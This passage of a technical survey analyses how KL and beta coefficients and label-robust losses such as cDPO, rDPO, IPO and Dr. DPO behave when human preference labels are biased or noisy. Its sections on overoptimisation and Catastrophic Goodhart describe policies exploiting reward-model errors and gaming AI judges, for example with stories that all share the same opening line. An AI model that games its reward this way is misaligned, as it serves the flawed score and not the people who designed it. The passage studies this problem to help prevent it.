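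This result covers corruption in general, including directional bias. An adversary could switch labels in favour of longer responses, and a bonus of 1.0 changes at most about a quarter of labels on average. But the bound has to hold for the most harmful choice of labels, so we can learn little from it about the effect of a mild preference for length. With 10% of labels corrupted, $\sqrt{\alpha}$ is already 0.32, and the omitted factors grow exponentially with the size of the rewards because the logistic curve is very flat at extreme probabilities.

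Zhou and colleagues also study labels that are randomly flipped to protect annotators' privacy. Their loss corrects for the flips by rescaling the labels, which also magnifies any corruption added after the flips. At a flip rate of 20%, the part of the bound due to that corruption grows by a factor of 1.7. This part does not grow if the corruption comes before the flips.

In this analysis, RLHF and DPO differ mainly in how much of the response space the comparisons must cover. The RLHF guarantee requires the data to cover only the differences between a good policy and a chosen reference policy. The DPO guarantee requires coverage for every policy in the class, which is often a much stronger condition. RLHF has this advantage because Zhou and colleagues analyse a pessimistic version of it, which scores each policy by the least favourable reward consistent with the data. Standard RLHF uses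 a single reward estimate and a KL penalty, so it may not have the same advantage.

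## What changing one global KL or beta coefficient can do

The simplest response to possibly biased labels is to change one coefficient for the whole dataset. A developer can lower the rationality coefficient ρ to model annotators as less consistent, or raise the KL coefficient β to keep the policy closer to the reference. Both changes apply equally to every comparison, so neither can target the biased ones.

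### A global ρ rescales the reward

With ρ included, the reward-model loss for one label is $-\log\sigma\big(\rho\,[r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)]\big)$. If a share $p$ of annotators choose $y_1$, the best-fitting reward difference $d$ between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is now

$$d = \frac{1}{\rho}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the Linda problem, where 75% of annotators choose the feminist bank teller, that answer leads by 1.1 when ρ = 1, by 2.2 when ρ = 0.5 and by 0.55 when ρ = 2. No positive ρ puts the correct answer ahead. Because ρ divides every difference by the same number, changing it does not change the ranking of all responses to all prompts.

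The argument holds exactly if the reward model can represent any reward function. It also holds for a network with a linear last layer, because doubling that layer's weights doubles every score. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, breaks the equivalence, since a larger ρ allows the same fit with smaller weights. Stopping training early also breaks it. Both change how closely the network fits weak patterns compared with strong ones, but they don't favour quality over length or flattery.

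If β stays fixed, lowering ρ makes the policy follow the labels more closely, which is the opposite of what a cautious developer would want. The optimal policy depends on $d/\beta$, which equals the annotators' log-odds divided by $\beta\rho$, and halving ρ doubles the learned rewards. The intuition that a low ρ means trusting the labels less comes from Bayesian inference, where a prior over rewards has more influence when the evidence is weak. Standard reward-model training has no such prior. If the developer standardises the scores before training the policy, ρ has no effect.

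### β sets the distance the policy moves

Written as log-odds for two responses to the same prompt, the formula for the optimal policy becomes

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

The sign of the learned difference decides which response gains, and β decides how much it gains.

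Suppose every prompt has two responses that the reference policy gives equal probability. On biased prompts, the better response is 0.5 higher in true quality, but annotators give the worse one a bonus of 1.0, so its learned reward is 0.5 higher. On clean prompts, the better response is 1 higher in both true quality and learned reward. The worse response on a biased prompt scores -0.5, the better response on a clean prompt scores 1, and the other two responses score 0. The last three columns of the table show the average score for different shares of biased prompts.

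| Policy | Probability of the worse response, biased prompts | Probability of the better response, clean prompts | 50% biased | 75% biased | 90% biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.125 | −0.063 | −0.175 |
| β = 5 | 0.525 | 0.550 | 0.144 | −0.059 | −0.181 |
| β = 1 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.210 | −0.051 | −0.207 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.252 | −0.123 | −0.347 |

When half the prompts are biased, following the labels closely is best, because the gains on clean prompts outweigh the losses on biased ones. When 90% are biased, any training makes the policy worse than the reference, and a large β only limits how much worse it gets.

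When the biased share is 75%, a moderate β is best. While β is large, each probability moves roughly in proportion to the learned gap, so clean prompts move about twice as far as biased ones. As β shrinks, both probabilities approach 1, and the policy no longer reflects the difference between strong and weak signals. In this example, training helps at first and then hurts whenever the biased share is between two thirds and four fifths.

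The pattern reverses if the bias produces the larger gaps in learned reward. Suppose the better response leads by 0.5 in true quality on every prompt, but on 30% of prompts a bonus of 2.5 puts the worse response ahead by 2 in learned reward. Training with β = 5 then makes the policy 0.006 worse than the reference, while β = 0.1 makes it 0.098 better. With a large β, the biased gaps dominate because they shift the policy more than the smaller, correct gaps do. With a small β, the policy almost always chooses the response with the higher learned reward, which is the better response on 70% of prompts.

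The best β depends on how many prompts are biased and how large the biased gaps are, and neither can be inferred from the labels alone. Tuning β on the same annotators' approval doesn't help, because they give the highest scores to the policy that follows their labels most closely, even when 90% of prompts are biased. Horter and colleagues use fixed coefficients only as baselines in their experiments on cognitively biased labels.

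A large β protects the reference policy's good habits, such as rarely agreeing with false beliefs, but it also preserves that policy's mistakes.

### Why a larger β can look more aggressive

Some descriptions of DPO suggest that a larger β makes training stronger. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li et al., 2024), for example, describes β as a setting that adjusts "the intensity of rewards". β also multiplies the whole gradient of the DPO loss, so a larger β means a larger first step.

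Both views are right about different stages of training. Let $m$ be the margin, the amount by which the policy has raised the log-odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ compared with the reference. If a share $p$ of the labels favour $y_1$, the slope of the DPO loss with respect to $m$ is

$$\beta\,\big(\sigma(\beta m) - p\big)$$

At the start $m$ is 0, so the initial push, $\beta\,(p-\tfrac12)$, is proportional to β. The push reaches zero when $m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the final margin is inversely proportional to β. With $p = 0.75$, raising β from 0.1 to 1 makes the initial push ten times as strong, but the margin ends at 1.1 instead of 11. If plain gradient descent could adjust each margin separately, the number of steps needed would scale with $1/\beta^2$, so β = 0.1 would take a hundred times as many steps as β = 1. A short run can therefore stop while the policy with the larger β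 is still further from the reference.

The common optimisers Adam and AdamW weaken the initial effect because they divide each parameter's update by a running measure of its recent gradient size, which cancels any constant factor in front of the loss. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ for a correctly ranked pair still shrinks faster when β is large, so that pair loses influence on the policy relative to others sooner.

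In real preference data, most pairs have only one label, so within the training set $p$ is 1 and the slope reaches zero only at an infinite margin, whatever β is. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about factual questions the model can't answer. The slope $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ is negative at every finite margin, so gradient descent keeps widening the margin. If a policy can memorise individual pairs, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data then limit how far the margin grows as much as β does.

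A single β also affects some pairs more strongly than others. The log-ratio in DPO is a sum over the tokens of a response, so a long response can get a large implicit reward from small changes in each token's probability. Lu and colleagues argue that DPO therefore overestimates the reward when the chosen response is the longer one and underestimates it when the chosen response is shorter. Changing β multiplies the sums for both responses by the same factor, so the imbalance remains.

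### Three sweeps that disagree

Recent experiments that varied β reached different conclusions about which values work best. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) trained a small model to do harder arithmetic. Huang and colleagues counted confident factual errors. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories.

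| | Hiss and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | The model's own judgements | UltraFeedback | A trained AI judge |
| Measure | Correct answers | Confident errors | Peak rating from a larger AI judge |
| Smallest β and its result | 0.1: 5.06% | 0.05: 1,701 | 0.002: 1,122 |
| Largest β and its result | 5: 13.56% | 0.2: 1,595 | 0.1: 357 |
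| Best β tested | 5 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

Hiss and colleagues used long sums that Qwen3-1.7B-Base had answered correctly in all eight attempts. Since every answer was right, the model compared its solutions in pairs and picked the clearer or more efficient one. DPO then trained the model on the best and worst solutions to each problem, and the researchers tested it on 200 harder sums. Accuracy rose steadily with β, from 5.06% at 0.1 through 8.75% at 0.5 to 13.56% at 5. Before DPO, the model scored 10.63%, so training with the usual β of 0.1 roughly halved its accuracy.

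Hiss and colleagues suspect that the model's own labels were too noisy to follow closely. Its rankings had an average correlation of only 0.15 with those of a much larger model. That explanation fits the worked example, but they did not report the same sweep with better labels, which would test it. They also used one learning rate and four passes through the data throughout, and the best β was the largest they tried. Training the model to imitate the correct solutions gave 14.62%, better than DPO at any β.

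Another result from the same study suggests that an anchor to the reference model limits the damage from misleading labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small model's rankings had a slight negative correlation (−0.20) with the larger model's. DPO on these rankings still raised accuracy from 67.8% to 69.3%, while σ-RRHF, which has no KL constraint and is anchored only by imitating the top-ranked solution, reduced it to 55.4%. σ-RRHF reached 64.6% with random rankings, so consistently misleading rankings did more harm than random ones. Hiss and colleagues think the missing constraint may explain the difference between the methods, though σ-RRHF also fits the ranking of all eight solutions, while DPO uses only the best and worst.

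Huang's team used DPO to train Mistral-7B-Instruct for one pass on 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and asked it 22,267 factual questions. They counted an error as confident if the model gave the tokens of a wrong answer an average probability of at least 95%. The model made 1,615 such errors before DPO, and afterward made 1,701 at β = 0.05, 1,630 at 0.1 and 1,595 at 0.2. The difference between the highest and lowest counts is about 0.5% of the questions. Another run with apparently the same settings as the β = 0.1 run gave 1,641, so the effect of β is probably real but small.

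Longer training mattered much more. In a separate test, confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. When Huang and colleagues capped each pair's margin, the number of confident errors after one pass stayed between 1,591 and 1,599 at all three values of β. This supports the view that β had acted by slowing margin growth. These errors are failures of knowledge and calibration, and the experiment doesn't show how many came from biased labels.

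Raychev and colleagues used online DPO, with an AI judge comparing the policy's new stories. They rated the policy with a 32-billion-parameter "Gold" judge, which they had trained on pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes. The policy's peak Gold Elo rating was 357 at β = 0.1 and 1,122 at β = 0.002. A difference of 400 Elo points means expected odds of about 10 to 1. Smaller values of β usually did better, although 0.02 slightly beat 0.01.

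The policy with β = 0.1 had barely changed when the run ended after about 260 steps. Its KL divergence was about 0.06, against 0.89 for β = 0.002, though the researchers had smoothed these figures. A longer run might have changed the comparison. The Gold judge had also labelled the training data for the smaller judge, and both judges came from the Qwen3 family, so the policy could score higher by matching a bias they shared.

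A high Gold rating appears to be an incomplete measure of good writing. In one of the study's main settings, 94% of the stories from the best-rated policy opened with the same line. In 80 paired comparisons between that kind of policy and one the Gold judge rated lower, a different AI judge preferred the higher-rated policy only 42 times. If training and evaluation share a bias, a small β will look good because the policy follows the labels closely, as happened in the biased example.

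The three results are compatible if the self-made arithmetic labels were mostly uninformative and the story judge mostly agreed with the Gold standard. But none of the experiments measured a known human bias, so a developer can't use them to choose β when annotators favour length or agreement.

### A poor reference model and wrong labels call for different values

The advice to lower β when data are "noisy" often concerns a different problem. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, distinguish low-quality text in the data used to build the reference model from pairs whose labels are reversed. They treat the KL-regularised objective as a search for the best policy within a distance η of the reference, and give the corresponding coefficient as

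$$\beta^*(\eta) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)]}{2\eta}}$$

When β is large, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is about $\mathrm{Var}[r]/(2\beta^2)$, and setting this equal to η gives the formula. With a reward variance of 1, a KL divergence of 0.5 corresponds to β = 1 and a KL divergence of 50 to β = 0.1, although the approximation is poor at the smaller β.

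The lemma shows only that a policy allowed to move further from the reference model needs a smaller β. Wu and colleagues link this to noise by arguing that if the reference model learned from bad text, good policies lie further from it, so the search needs a larger radius.

Experiments support using a smaller β when the reference model is worse. The reference models were trained on text of varying quality, while the DPO pairs stayed the same. On film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, β = 0.01 did better than 0.1 when all the reference model's training text was of low quality. On Anthropic's HH dialogues, the reference model was degraded by training it on rejected responses, and the best β fell as the share of rejected responses rose.

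When Wu's team randomly flipped the labels on 40% of the film-review pairs, a policy trained with a smaller β still did worse than one trained on the original labels. With 10% or 30% of labels flipped, the policy also moved away from the reference policy more slowly.

No single β can undo random flips, because flips shrink large reward gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. At a flip rate of 40%, restoring the original policy would require a β 5.4 times smaller for a true gap of 1 and 8.2 times smaller for a true gap of 3. With limited data, a smaller β also magnifies chance errors in the learned gaps. Wu and colleagues therefore designed Dr. DPO to handle random flips.

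Lowering β is even worse when the bias is directional, because the learned gap already has the wrong sign. If a developer has both a weak reference model and biased labels, the weak model is a reason to use a small β, but the biased labels may be a reason to use a large one.

### From overoptimisation curves to later studies

The rise and fall in the 75% column of the table resembles a well-known pattern called reward overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for true preferences and trained smaller ones on its labels. As they optimised a policy against a small reward model, its score kept rising, but the score from the large one eventually fell. With $s$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the large model's score by

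$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = s\,(a - b\,s), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = s\,(a - b\log s)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the size of the reward model. The best-of-$N$ curve peaks at $s = a/(2b)$. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the best true score at a given distance. In that experiment it worked much like stopping earlier, which is what the two-response example would lead one to expect.

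These curves show the errors of a small reward model trained on limited data. The large model's labels defined the truth, so the experiment contained no labelling bias. If the large model had learned from human labels, any bias in them would have counted as true quality.

Gao and colleagues' study predates DPO. A 2024 follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found similar curves for DPO and two related methods, even though these methods have no separate reward model to exploit. Quality could peak before the first pass through the data was complete.

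Raychev and colleagues show that a policy's Gold rating depends on more than the size of the KL divergence. They compared AI judges that give an immediate verdict with judges that first write out their reasoning. The reasoning judges agreed with the Gold judge more often on a fixed test set, but policies trained by the immediate judges reached higher peak Gold ratings in seven of eight comparisons. By the end of training, policies trained by reasoning judges had fallen an average of 130 points from their peak, compared with 60 for those trained by immediate judges.

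The ratings of larger policies sometimes declined sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the rating of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 steps and that of a 4-billion-parameter policy after about 320, while smaller policies were still near their peak at the end. This may be because more capable policies find a judge's weaknesses faster, although Raychev and colleagues did not test this. A β that is safe for one policy and judge may therefore fail for another pair.

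In their β sweep, by contrast, lower values raised the ratings from both the training judge and the Gold judge. The expected fall in the Gold judge's ratings might appear only with longer training or even smaller values, or the two judges might have been too similar for it to show.

### Rare errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. A policy can usually answer like the reference but, with a small probability $q$, pick from a set of responses whose learned rewards are at least $t$ too high. If the reference produces a response from that set with probability $\delta$, the policy's KL divergence is at most $q\log(1/\delta)$, while its average learned reward rises by about $qt$.

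Which of these two amounts is larger depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose errors above $t$ have probability $t^{-3}$, a heavy-tailed distribution. With $t = 1{,}000$ and $q = 0.03$, the learned reward rises by about 30 and the KL divergence is at most 0.62. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $q = 0.001$, the reward rises by about 1,000 and the divergence is at most 0.04. Exploiting larger errors yields more reward with less divergence, so no value of β rules out the exploit. The policy's true quality hardly changes in the second case, because the policy still behaves like the reference 99.9% of the time.

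Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They also prove that weakening the penalty can lead to very high true quality when errors have light tails and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. The reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed errors, so the catastrophic case is a risk for possible rewards and does not describe current ones.

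A fixed bonus for an attribute can add at most $b$, so it is not heavy-tailed. But if annotators favour flattering answers that are also less accurate, the bonus is not independent of quality, and the theorem's reassuring result, which requires independence, may not apply.

A bonus for each extra word lies between these cases. Suppose the reference policy's response lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 200 words, all responses are equally good, and the learned reward adds 0.0002 per word. An average response earns a bonus of only 0.04, but the optimal policy's mean length is 333 words at β = 0.1 and 1,000 words at β = 0.05. At β = 0.04, the reward cancels the exponential decline in probability with length, so the mean length is infinite. Real systems cap response length, but the example shows how a small change in β can turn a mild bias into a severe one.

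One alternative is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, the average over the reference policy of $\big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - 1\big)^2$. It makes it far more expensive to turn a very rare response into a fairly common one. If $e(x,y)$ is the error in the learned reward, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e] \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e]}$$

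so a policy with a small chi-squared divergence cannot gain much from errors, as long as their variance is finite. In the heavy-tailed example, the attempt to use errors of 1,000,000 with probability 0.001 would have a chi-squared divergence of about a trillion.

Audrey Huang, Wenhao Zhan and colleagues (2024) build this idea into DPO in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Their method, χPO, adds the probability ratio to its logarithm in DPO's implicit reward. They prove that χPO needs good data coverage only for the policy it is compared with, while DPO's guarantee requires broad coverage. The change reduces errors from sparse data, and the proof assumes that labels follow the true reward.

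Chi-squared regularisation cannot reverse a directional bias. In the two-response example, with a penalty of β times the chi-squared divergence, the policy chooses the worse response on biased prompts with probability $\tfrac12 + \frac{0.5}{8\beta}$, capped at 1. This is 56% at β = 1 and 100% at β = 0.125 or below. The policy moves by a different amount than under a KL penalty, but still towards the response the biased labels favour.

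The effect of a given β also depends on which divergence is used as the penalty. Wu and colleagues compared several divergences on the HH dialogues by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to the one in the dataset. At β = 0.1, the rate was 54.4% with KL and 41.2% with one of the alternatives. With β tuned for each, KL reached 55.4% at β = 0.15 and the alternative reached 58.5% at β = 0.000001. Comparing penalties at a single β can therefore make one look bad when it is only too strong at that β.

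### Preference collapse

Even a perfect reward model does not make the policy reproduce the range of human preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a KL penalty passes the reference policy's preferences on to the trained policy. At β = 1, the trained policy's odds between two responses are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the odds among annotators. The trained policy therefore matches the annotators' preferences only if the reference policy gives both responses equal probability. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the trained policy almost never gives one of the responses although many people prefer it.

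Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, 70% of people prefer tea to coffee, and the reference policy suggests coffee 99% of the time. At β = 1, the trained policy suggests tea only 2.3% of the time. At β = 0.1, it suggests tea 98% of the time, almost ignoring the 30% who prefer coffee. A β of about 0.16 would match the 70% preference for tea, but a prompt with a different reference probability would need a different value.

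Replacing KL with another divergence from the same general family does not solve this, because the result still depends on the reference probabilities. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early can reduce the problem, but it does not solve it, because the target itself is skewed.

They found that reference probabilities were very uneven in practice. When they drew two responses to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B, the model usually gave one of them nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more balanced. They suspect that length is one cause, because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities and tends to fall rapidly as the response gets longer. The test probably exaggerates the loss of minority opinions, since it compared only two exact wordings and people can express the same opinion in many ways.

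Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a reward for varied output, the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$. The optimal policy then gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, which matches the annotators' preferences exactly under the Bradley-Terry model. Used alone, the new reward made the small model OPT-1.3B produce nonsense, because most strings of tokens are meaningless and the reward model had not learned to give them low scores. A modified version uses the new term only for responses that are reasonably likely under the reference policy, and the usual KL term for the rest. This version reduced the mismatch between policy and reward model, measured as a KL divergence, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

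Matching the annotators is a sensible goal when they disagree about a matter of taste, such as drinks, but if they share an error, the method reproduces it as often as they make it. On the Linda problem, for example, a policy that perfectly matched the labels would choose the feminist bank teller over the correct answer 75% of the time.

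## Loss functions built to tolerate wrong labels

A global coefficient treats every comparison alike. A different loss function can treat pairs differently, depending on how well each label agrees with the policy's current ranking. Let

$$\Delta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

be the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so that the DPO loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. A label looks suspicious when $\Delta$ is well below zero, because the policy then ranks the two responses the other way round.

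Each training step pushes $\Delta$ up or down in proportion to the slope of the loss. For DPO, the upward push is $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is 0.98 at $\Delta=-4$. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider a push this large risky when the label is wrong.

### Label smoothing

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It treats every label as wrong with probability $\varepsilon$:

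$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The push is now $1-\varepsilon-\sigma(\Delta)$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a suspicious pair at $\Delta=-4$ still gets a push of 0.78, so smoothing gives little protection against it. Smoothing has a larger effect on pairs that the policy already ranks as labelled. For these, the push reaches zero at $\Delta=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}=1.39$ and is negative beyond that, so training cannot keep widening the margin on a memorised pair.

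Smoothing shrinks the learned quality gap further instead of correcting for random flips. If a share $q$ of labels favour $y_1$, the best-fitting policy under cDPO predicts that $y_1$ is preferred with probability $(1-\varepsilon)q+\varepsilon(1-q)$, which is the same as flipping a further share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random. With a true quality gap of 1 and 20% of labels flipped, DPO learns a gap of 0.57, and cDPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ learns a gap of 0.34.

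### Correcting for a known flip rate

In 2024 Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan derived a loss, known as robust DPO or rDPO, that does undo uniform flips on average. Let $\ell=-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ be the loss on the label as recorded and $\bar\ell=-\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ the loss on the opposite label. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell-\varepsilon\,\bar\ell}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

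To see why this works, let $\ell$ be the loss on the true label. The recorded label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise $\ell$ and $\bar\ell$ swap places. The expected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell-\varepsilon\bar\ell\,\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\bar\ell-\varepsilon\ell\,\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

$$=\frac{\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big]\,\ell}{1-2\varepsilon}=\ell$$

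because $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2=1-2\varepsilon$.

The correction works on average, without identifying which labels are wrong. It pushes a suspicious pair harder than DPO, with a push of 1.32 at $\Delta=-4$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, and relies on labels for similar pairs to cancel the error. The push never falls to zero, so if each pair has only one label, a policy that can memorise pairs can lower this loss without limit.

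Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, reach the same target another way. Their method, unbiased DPO (UDPO), leaves the label alone and adds the flips to the policy's prediction. If the policy predicts the recorded label with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ before flips, it predicts it with probability $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\sigma(-\Delta)$ after them. The negative logarithm of this, without a constant, is

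$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UDPO}}=-\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1},\qquad a=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With unlimited labels and uniform flips, UDPO and rDPO recover the same preferences, but they treat individual pairs with suspicious labels differently. When $\varepsilon=0.2$, the magnitude of UDPO's gradient with respect to $\Delta$ shrinks to 0.05 at $\Delta=-4$, because the assumed flip rate already accounts for such labels. It is largest at $\Delta=\frac12\log a\approx-0.69$, so training concentrates on pairs whose two responses the policy scores similarly.

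Nobody knows the true flip rate, so Wang and colleagues tune $a$ by trial. They prove that assuming too high a rate does no harm, but their proof assumes that everyone would choose the same response if no labels were flipped. If instead 73% of people prefer the better response and no labels are flipped, assuming a 20% flip rate raises the learned gap from 1 to 2.04. The responses are still ranked correctly, but the policy moves twice as far from the reference.

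### A squared loss

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the logarithm with a square. In the notation of Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\big(\Delta-\tfrac12\big)^2$$

Under IPO, a pair with a suspicious label at $\Delta=-4$ gets a gradient of magnitude 9, far larger than under DPO. IPO instead protects against wrong labels through its fixed target of ½, which stops the policy from becoming extremely confident about any pair.

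If a share $q$ of labels favour $y_1$, the best-fitting difference is $q-\frac12$. Flipping labels uniformly at rate $\varepsilon$ multiplies every such difference by $1-2\varepsilon$, so a developer who knows $\varepsilon$ can correct for the flips by multiplying β by the same factor. In DPO, no single value of β corrects all the differences.

### Reducing the weight of contradicted labels

Liang and colleagues give each pair a push that first rises as the policy disagrees with the label, then falls:

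$$w_{\mathrm{ROPO}}=\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\;\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[1+\alpha\,\sigma(\Delta)\big]$$

The constant $\alpha\ge 1$ sets the strength of the damping. With $\alpha=6$, the push peaks at 1 near $\Delta=-0.34$ and falls towards 0.49 as $\Delta$ becomes more negative.

ROPO alternates this training with a filter that drops the pairs with the largest losses. Liang and colleagues show that DPO's losses are a poor basis for such a filter. If 30% of labels are flipped and true preferences are 60%, a flipped pair is guaranteed to have a larger loss than a clean one only if the policy's predictions are already within 4 percentage points of their final values.

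Dr. DPO, the method Wu and colleagues designed for random flips, uses one loss for the whole dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr.\,DPO}}=-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\Delta)^{1/\beta'}\big]$$

Each pair's weight relative to DPO is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta)^{1/\beta'}$. A smaller $\beta'$ more heavily discounts pairs that look mislabeled, and a very large $\beta'$ recovers ordinary DPO.

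The formula in Wu and colleagues' paper trains on the most favourable reweighting of the data within some distance of the original, so it discounts the pairs the policy fits worst, including those with wrong labels. They describe this as distributionally robust optimisation, but that term normally means training on the least favourable reweighting, which would emphasise those pairs.

The table compares how strongly each loss pushes the policy toward the label on one pair. A negative number means that training moves the policy away from the label. The numbers assume a flip rate of 20% for losses that need one, β′ = 1, and an average $\sigma(\Delta)$ of 0.5 over the data. The learning rate can offset differences in overall size between losses, so the useful comparison is within each row.

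| Loss | Policy contradicts label (Δ = −4) | Policy is neutral (Δ = 0) | Policy agrees (Δ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| rDPO | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| IPO | 9.00 | 1.00 | −7.00 |
| ROPO, α = 6 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| UDPO | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Reducing the weight of suspicious pairs too early can do harm. For randomly flipped labels, Zhu et al. find that reweighting is guaranteed to help only once the flip rate exceeds the average probability that the policy gives to the opposite of the true label. That probability is 50% at the start of training, so reducing a pair's weight then removes more good information than bad.

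### Caution about close votes

DPO-PRO (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*) optimizes for the worst case, but only over the labels. It starts from an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer $y_1$, based on several votes or on an AI judge's stated probabilities. It then allows the true probability to differ from $q$ by up to $\sqrt{\delta q(1-q)}$ and uses the value in that range that gives the highest loss. The constant $\delta$, which Kim and colleagues call $\rho$, sets how cautious the method is.

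The resulting loss is the DPO loss plus a penalty of $\sqrt{\delta q(1-q)}\,|\Delta|$, with a cap that keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. Setting δ = 0.1 reduces the learned difference for a 90–10 vote from 2.20 to 1.42. If the vote is closer than about 65–35, the penalty outweighs the majority and no preference is learned.

If a pair has a single label, $q$ is 0 or 1 and the penalty vanishes, leaving plain DPO. Most human preference data has one label per pair, so a developer would have to collect more votes or smooth the labels before the penalty had any effect. Smoothing gives every pair the same $q$ or $1-q$, so the penalty cannot distinguish close votes from clear ones.

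### Reversing labels and learning weights

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) goes further and lets training reverse a label. Posterior label correction, the method it introduces, standardises $\Delta$ by subtracting its recent average and dividing by its recent standard deviation. It then uses the result to split each pair's weight among three losses: DPO on the label, DPO on the opposite label, and a loss that pulls $\Delta$ towards zero in case the pair is a tie. Training starts as ordinary DPO and gradually introduces the correction.

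Standardising can push a correctly labelled pair with a small positive $\Delta$ below the average, which counts as evidence that its label is wrong. In one diagnostic test with only 5% of labels flipped, the opposite labels received 26.5% of the total weight. With 20% flipped, a flipped pair had a larger reversal weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reversal still seems to help, since removing it reduced the win rate against DPO, averaged over four benchmarks, from 59.0% to 51.6%.

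Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, train a small network to weight each preference pair, using the difference and the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards as inputs. To train this network without trusted labels, PACMR-DPO makes a trial update of the policy, translates some prompts into Chinese and back, and adjusts the network so that the policy ranks the same two responses in the same order for both versions of the prompt.

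### When errors concentrate on some pairs

Corrections that assume a flip rate can fail even when the assumed rate matches the true average. Suppose everyone would prefer the better response if there were no errors, but labels are flipped 65% of the time on a quarter of the pairs, perhaps because the worse response is longer, and 5% of the time on the rest. The average flip rate is then 20%.

If a share $q$ of the labels favour the better response, rDPO behaves as if the share were

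$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

In the first group $q$ is 0.35, so correcting for 20% flips gives 0.25, which still favours the worse response. In the second group $q$ is 0.95, which gives 1.25. No probability can be that high, so the policy keeps increasing the difference without limit. The corrected share is wrong in both groups, although its average across all pairs is 1, which is correct.

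The correction also makes the error in the reversed group larger, increasing the worse response's lead in learned reward from 0.62 to 1.10. At β = 1, if the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the worse response becomes 3 times as likely as the better one, compared with 1.9 times without the correction.

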